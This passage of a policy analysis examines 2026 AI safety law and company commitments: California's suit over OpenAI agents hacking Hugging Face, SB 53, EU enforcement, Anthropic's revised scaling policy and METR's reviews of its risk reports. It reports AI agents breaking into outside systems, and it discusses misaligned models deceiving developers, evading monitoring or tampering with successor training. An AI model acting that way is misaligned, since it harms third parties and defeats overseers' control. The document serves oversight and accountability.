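California also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. Bonta opened a formal inquiry in September and served a subpoena later that month. The state says OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI was already supposed to give Bonta's office timely information about its operations before regular meetings under the memorandum. If the allegation is true, that arrangement failed when the state most needed it. It is less clear whether OpenAI would also have breached the memorandum, because the document doesn't mention incidents.

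Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Anthropic's and Meta's models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, which helps OpenAI answer the charge that its culture was unusually reckless, but helps less with the charge that it misdescribed its own safeguards.

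Bonta wants a court to order secure testing and proper monitoring, and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to. He is also seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The penalty would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI, if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, but it could be enormous if the court counted every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The court order probably matters more either way.

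The suit does not appear to seek enforcement of the 2025 terms. The complaint's heading cites neither the memorandum nor the charity law behind it, and its introduction doesn't mention the agreement. The memorandum leaves both sides' rights in other litigation untouched, so Bonta didn't need it to sue. He may also have found the consumer law easier to use. He can compare what OpenAI published with what it did to show that it misled the public, whereas showing that directors had considered profit in a safety decision would require evidence of what they were thinking.

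That second approach could affect many companies besides OpenAI. If California wins, a company that describes its safeguards inaccurately could be liable for the description, even if the safeguards were voluntary. That would give companies a reason to describe their safeguards accurately, but also to publish less about them.

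## Laws in California and the European Union that require disclosure

A company that fears a lawsuit over its safety claims can make fewer claims. Since January 2026, California has limited this option for the largest AI developers by requiring them to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report their risk assessments when they release a model. The European Union (EU) has similar rules and, since August 2026, has had the power to fine companies that break them. Under both systems, each company still writes most of its own safety policy.

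### What SB 53 requires

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. OpenAI could decide for itself in 2025 that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", but SB 53 defines the term by the amount of computing used in training, a figure outsiders often can't see.

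A large developer's framework must describe how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The act doesn't set the thresholds or specify which safeguards are enough. But the developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so the law firm Davis Polk describes the act as more than a disclosure law.

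The developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, before or when it releases each new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without supervision, or escaping control.

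Google's defence of its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be much weaker under this law. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google could argue that an "experimental" release fits that exception, but the argument would not be very convincing for a release that includes every free user.

SB 53 does not require outside testing. As under the Seoul commitments, a developer that involved no outside evaluators can comply by saying so, unless it promised more in its own framework. Developers may also redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*.

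### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
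- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The list is narrow, and an AI agent that breaks into another company without physically hurting anyone would probably have to fit the last category. The developer makes the first judgement about whether it does, so it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Even if OpenAI did report it, the public might not find out, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The office will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027.

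Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Apollo argues that some of the worst harms could arise before release, and these summaries give a public body at least some information about that period.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a breach of the act, or use a contract to stop them from doing so. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share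 the reports made through it with their directors every quarter.

These protections do not cover talking to journalists. To be protected, the six people who told Kahn that Superalignment never got its promised computing power would have had to complain to an official instead, and a missed promise about computing power might not have qualified.

A large developer that breaks its framework, misses a required report or makes a misleading statement about its compliance can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Model Republic argues that the penalty does little to deter a company such as OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion.

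### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and the Midas Project alleged that the company had violated SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the case as a possible first test of the law.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the model as the first release the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity. This was a precaution, since OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating in cybersecurity calls for safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. These are separate from measures that stop users from hacking with the model.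 The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It reads the clause as applying only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card.

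Critics were not persuaded. Steven Adler, Zvi Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and OpenAI admits it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The group also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release.

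The strongest point against OpenAI is the timing. It published the extra condition in a document that accompanied the model, so the promise had not been replaced before it fell due. Based on Nolan's description of the clause, "not kept" is the better verdict, though a court could accept OpenAI's reading. If a court rejected that reading, good faith might not protect the company, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework.

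The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty over the complaint is publicly known. Bonta's suit against OpenAI that November concerned the Hugging Face attack and relied on other laws, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

### The European code of practice

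The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by 13 independent experts, gives companies one recognised way to show that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those that pose what the act calls systemic risk.

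Under the safety chapter, a signatory adopts a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models. It also gives the office a report for each model on the risks it found and the safeguards it chose, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market.

The chapter also requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own testing. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The duty is still firmer than OpenAI's promise to use outsiders "when available and feasible", because the company must be able to justify skipping the outside evaluation to a regulator. The public gets less information than the regulator does, since signatories publish only summaries of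 their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the full signatories of the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) notes that Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still obey the AI Act, and the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that have not signed the code must demonstrate their compliance by other means.

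### Enforcement so far

The Commission could not investigate or fine model providers until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, roughly the pace Anthropic had reportedly reached by early 2026, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. The AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

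The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In some, it asked developers about security, monitoring and independent external evaluations, but the Commission did not name the recipients (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

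Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. As of 6 December, the Commission had said publicly only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

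Any case will probably depend on whether the act covers models still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). If the lawyers are right, a company's safety duties would be weakest during testing, which is when OpenAI's agents did their damage.

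Enforcement also depends heavily on companies' own reports. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about test results and computing use.

### How a company can lawfully weaken its framework

Under SB 53, a large developer can weaken its framework at any time. It must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change or find the justification adequate. The law's literal wording would let a company release a model under weaker terms several weeks before the public saw them. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by first narrowing the relevant clause in its framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing"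 because the law requires so little.

A company can also keep its more demanding promises out of the document that binds it. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its older, more detailed voluntary safety policy. Model Republic, drawing on the Midas Project's research, found that the new document defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a central commitment from the voluntary policy. SB 53 allows this, but it bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, including statements about whether it is keeping its voluntary commitments.

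Signatories of the European code can also revise their frameworks, but they must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. The revised framework must still be state of the art, so the office has grounds to object to a weaker one. California's attorney general has no comparable standard to apply. However, Californians can read the framework and the company's reasons for changing it, subject to redactions, while Europeans may see only a summary.

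Whether California should set minimum standards is a harder question. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, argues that the law's flexibility may be a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know the best safeguards. Model Republic agrees that politicians shouldn't write the technical rules, but would have an independent body write them, as the United States does with accounting standards. That seems better than letting the companies write their own. Companies that must follow their own frameworks take a greater risk when they publish ambitious promises, and a minimum standard would limit how much they could weaken them.

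### Federal action in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, even when they involve promises that no law required. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reported. By comparing internal records with marketing, the agency could check claims that outsiders can't verify. But its power over deception doesn't let it force a company that has made no claims to publish anything. The subpoenas also don't establish that either company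 did anything wrong.

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go well beyond SB 53 by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws, including California's, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

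## Anthropic's 2026 safety policy: risk reports and outside review

Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is separate from its SB 53 framework. Its central promise was that Anthropic would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew that promise and made new ones, mostly about disclosure: regular risk reports, a public list of safety goals and, in some circumstances, outside review. It has published the reports on time, and they include some embarrassing admissions. Outside reviewers have been more satisfied with the reports' conclusions than with the evidence in them.

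### How the old policy worked

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned what more capable models would be like.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The deployment safeguards were meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They included classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

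The policy also required Anthropic to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards."

Anthropic could still rewrite the thresholds and safeguards, and in March 2025 it dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance, the promise behind the ASL-4 dispute. On 14 May 2025, the same month that ASL-3 came into force, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main threats at this level didn't depend on theft. Anthropic also reported small lapses in its public log of the policy. One round of tests in the first year finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic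 techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. For each dangerous ability, it sets out two lists of safeguards. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" this list on its own.

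The two lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. The industry list calls for a strong argument that even a hostile state could not steal the model's weights, and that even a malicious employee could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own list includes completing ambitious security research projects, keeping central records of all critical AI development and testing its models' behaviour. Anthropic could do all of these useful things and still not meet the industry standard.

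Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it will delay until it matches their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race against a careless competitor, where keeping the old promise would have hurt Anthropic the most. Version 3.1, from April, adds that Anthropic can also pause in other circumstances, which was already true and isn't a commitment.

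### The argument over the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had already defended early commitments as first drafts. Anthropic (2026) made a similar case when it announced version 3.0, and gave three reasons why the old approach no longer worked:

- Thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.
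- Governments had not stepped in. Anthropic had hoped that the approach of dangerous thresholds would persuade them and other companies to act together.
- One company might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

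Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. He also pointed out that if the industry list is what it takes to keep the world safe, then anything less on Anthropic's own list is presumably insufficient by the company's own account.

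Nathan Calvin of Encode later included the rewrite in a list of complaints about Anthropic, because the rewrite abandoned a unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces the long reply from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Amodei pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety over the past year. For example, it had powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against their use for hacking. He thought the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

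That example shows that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model when no rule requires it to. But the old promise was valuable because outsiders didn't have to rely on the company's judgement when a pause would be most expensive. The critics' reading of the promise was also reasonable, since Anthropic called it a commitment in its own documents and wrote in the introduction to version 3.0 that the previous policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did.

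On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, it withdrew its promise to pause, and the timing looks uncomfortable. Anthropic says it acted openly and before its models reached the higher levels. Nobody has shown that a pause was already due, so the promise counts as replaced rather than broken, though the replacement is much weaker on pausing.

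### What Anthropic promised instead

Anthropic promises to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover all of Anthropic's public models. It must also cover any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either from misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, or from automated research. For each danger, Anthropic must describe the evidence and its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also report where its safeguards departed from what the previous report described.

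If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses new risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start from that determination, not from when staff begin using the model, so outsiders can't tell when the deadline falls.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. But if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger competitors already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. This stronger check is sensible because a company in a race could use that argument to justify almost anything.

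The second new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is a method for attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that finds more flaws than all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than hard commitments and promises to grade its progress. It says it will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier merely because it can't reach it.

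On 2 April 2026, just over five weeks after publishing the roadmap, Anthropic announced that it had met two of the goals by launching its ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic reported on its progress as promised, but launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and outsiders can't read the internal report. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects under way, which should be more informative.

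### When outsiders must review a report

Anthropic promises to "work toward" comprehensive public review of its risk reports. It must obtain a full review only when two conditions are both true:

- The report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research.
- The public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions. The board, the Trust, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer can each decide that a report meets this description.

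Under the first condition, a model could be dangerously good at biology and the public report could have large gaps without triggering a compulsory review. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its models did not yet require a review, although it was already running pilots.

The terms of a full review are much stronger than the conditions that trigger it. Reviewers must have experience testing for dangerous abilities. They, their managers and their organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither the reviewers nor their managers may have a close personal relationship with anyone at the company. Anthropic must also look for reviewers with an incentive to be candid, such as organisations whose income and reputation don't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

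Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only the redactions Anthropic needs to make for legal reasons. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the report's reasoning, point out where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They may not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic may not otherwise restrict what they publish, including criticism of its conduct during the review.

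### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's corporate structure includes an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees select a growing share of the company's directors and are meant to have no financial stake in it. *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous critical assessment of Anthropic, calls the Trust real and meaningful but weaker than a casual reader of Anthropic's description might think. One reason is that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have wide discretion.

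Version 3.0 gave the Trust a fairly passive role in outside review. Anthropic had to consult it about the choice of reviewers and send it each finished report. Version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, gave the Trust three further rights. It can request an outside review of all or part of any risk report, even if the two conditions aren't met. It can approve or reject Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must also brief it regularly on training, tests, safeguards and risk analyses.

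The power to request a review is the most important of these because it takes the decision away from the executives who wrote and approved the report. But a review requested by the Trust can be private, so the public might never learn its findings. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* pointed out that the Trust had not used the power by August.

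The policy mainly gives the Trust powers over information. It gives the Trust no general veto over Anthropic's models, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust but doesn't need its consent, so in principle the board could remove the new powers.

### The other amendments

Anthropic amended the policy four times in the five months after the rewrite. It records each change in the document and publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, which is sooner than SB 53 requires.

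Two of the amendments concern the threshold for automating AI research, which helps determine when outside review becomes compulsory. Version 3.0 put the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, and version 3.1 specified faster progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, adds that a steady or slowing pace doesn't count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. This clarification, which makes the threshold harder to cross, is meant to ensure that the threshold captures the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration.

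Before the July version, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance saw the unredacted report. Now at least 200 employees must see it, and the rest get a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic explained that some information is important to its risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change weakens a check on the redactions, because the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much.

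Other changes in July tightened some requirements and loosened others. Anthropic must now disclose the existence of every redaction, which it says it had already done in February. But it may publish a report that describes its models as they stood up to 30 days earlier.

### The reports so far

Anthropic began writing risk reports before the policy required them. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published a similar report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because it had promised one for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

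| Report | Due | Published | METR's reviews | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | No date | 28 October 2025 | 28 October 2025 | Voluntary |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | With a model more capable than Opus 4.5 | 10 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | Voluntary |
| First risk report | No earlier report to count from | 24 February 2026 | Automated research, 8 May 2026 | Voluntary |
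| Second risk report | 24 May to 24 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Misalignment, 20 October; automated research, 5 November 2026 | Voluntary, on the public evidence |
| Third risk report | 14 November 2026 to 14 February 2027 | Not by 6 December 2026 | None yet | Depends on Anthropic's view of the research threshold, or a request from the Trust |

The second report came out ten days before the deadline. It describes Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication, which was the full allowance Anthropic had given itself that month.

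The early reviews led to some changes. For the review of its Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic gave METR five passages it had cut from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic sent a revised report during the review, so METR published a separate assessment of each version (METR, 2026).

In its first risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took account of changes that Anthropic was planning, and still found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) also published its original review, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see how the assessment changed. This is a good sign for the reviews' independence. However, the inadequate argument had been Anthropic's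 official position for more than two months before an outsider publicly assessed it.

### What Anthropic disclosed in August

In its second risk report, which is 186 pages long, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model, which it calls Model 2 and has no plans to release. Under the old practice of publishing safety results only with a product, outsiders might not have heard of this model.

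The Next Web considered a disclosure about biological and chemical weapons more serious. For eleven months, Anthropic had run its contractors' 133 million conversations with Claude without the classifiers that block dangerous content. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no more than "low".

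The dates imply that the gap affected the first report too. Anthropic adopted these protections in May 2025, so an eleven-month gap in them must have lasted into the spring of 2026. Anthropic therefore didn't know about the gap when it described the safeguards in February. It had also committed in Version 3.0 to maintain protections at least as strong as the existing ones, but it only partly did so. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the general public, so the gap was less dangerous than it appears from the number of conversations.

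Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praised the company's candour, and Anthropic's report does disclose much that the company could have kept quiet. Anthropic had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run and, in another case, had run AI agents without monitoring or restrictions while they had access to sensitive resources. Its grading in training had also often put pressure on models' written reasoning, much like Google's mistake with Gemini 4 Argon. However, some gaps in Anthropic's monitoring appear only in the unredacted version.

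### METR's review of the misalignment section

In its October review, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models in high-stakes settings was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model working inside an AI company might, for example, tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence about its own safety.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument into eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly. Others are that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rates its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work against severe, pervasive misalignment. Broadly, METR's reviewers accepted the overall conclusion while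 rejecting some of the claims.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and they called the review relatively lightweight. METR had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced in September that it would give outside evaluators employee-like access.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model too weak to carry out a catastrophe is safe whatever its goals, but that protection disappears as models improve, and Anthropic is trying to improve them quickly.

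The reviewers agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found the work behind it too weak to establish it, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which is a serious problem for a document meant to warn people when the risk rises.

Examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public report led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have come away too reassured on this point. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redactions, since describing gaps in monitoring could help someone exploit them. Still, outside review is most useful in this situation, because the reviewers could warn the public that the public version was too reassuring without revealing the examples.

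Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions. But a full review under the policy wouldn't allow a veto. The voluntary reviews are welcome, but they have given the public weaker guarantees than compulsory ones would.

### METR's review of the automated research section

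METR published its second review of the August report on 5 November, after a deeper investigation inside Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The same day, METR published a separate report on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed.

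If Anthropic reached the same conclusion, it would need a full outside review of its next report unless it could publish that report without significant redactions. July's clarification about a steady pace wouldn't help it much, because METR measured an actual increase. But the low end of METR's range is well below a doubling, so Anthropic could reasonably say the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's findings but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

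Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the acceleration report. McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their research. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it relies on the company's cooperation.

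These reviews did not cover the chemical and biological sections, where Anthropic had found the gap in its filters. SecureBio, which studies biological threats, addressed these in a report on one of Anthropic's risk reports. SecureBio's report describes how an outside assessor could reach public conclusions if the company shared all the non-public data behind its assessment and answered follow-up questions. METR's October reviewers had far less access than that.

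### How Anthropic has done on each promise

| Promise | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards (until February 2026) | Anthropic withdrew it openly, and no pause is known to have been due | Replaced |
| Publish a risk report every three to six months | Reports on 24 February and 14 August 2026 | Kept |
| Publish a safety roadmap and report on its goals | Published in February 2026, with an update on 2 April | Kept |
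| Maintain protections against chemical and biological misuse | Classifiers were off for contractors' conversations for eleven months | Partly kept |
| Report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described | Disclosed the gap in its classifiers in August | Kept in this case |
| "Aim to minimize" redactions | Withheld examples made METR less confident in Anthropic's monitoring | Too vague to judge |
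| "Work toward" comprehensive public review | METR reviewed one section of the first report and two of the second | Too vague to judge |
| Obtain a full review of a significantly redacted report on a highly capable model | Anthropic has not publicly declared the threshold crossed; METR thinks the July models may have crossed it | No verdict: not yet due on Anthropic's reading |
| Conduct a review when the Trust requests one | No request by August 2026 | No verdict: not yet due |
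| Commission an outside check on its procedures about once a year | The first under version 3.0 falls due around February 2027 | No verdict: not yet due |

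## OpenAI in 2026: safety teams reorganised around the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI reorganised its safety staff several times between February and August 2026. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. OpenAI then promised to explain what had happened, revise its safety framework and involve outside organisations. It published a full account quickly and gave METR good access to part of the evidence. By December it had not published a revised framework and had fired three safety researchers. One of them was its main technical contact with METR.

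### Changes to the safety teams

OpenAI moved the seven members of its Mission Alignment team to other teams early in the year, Platformer reported in February. OpenAI had created the team in 2024 to promote the company's stated mission, so the change probably had little effect on safety testing. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left the company by August.

In a larger reorganisation in July, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, according to TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Johannes Heidecke, who had defended OpenAI's shorter safety tests in 2025, left after two years as head of safety systems, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about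 models and launches.

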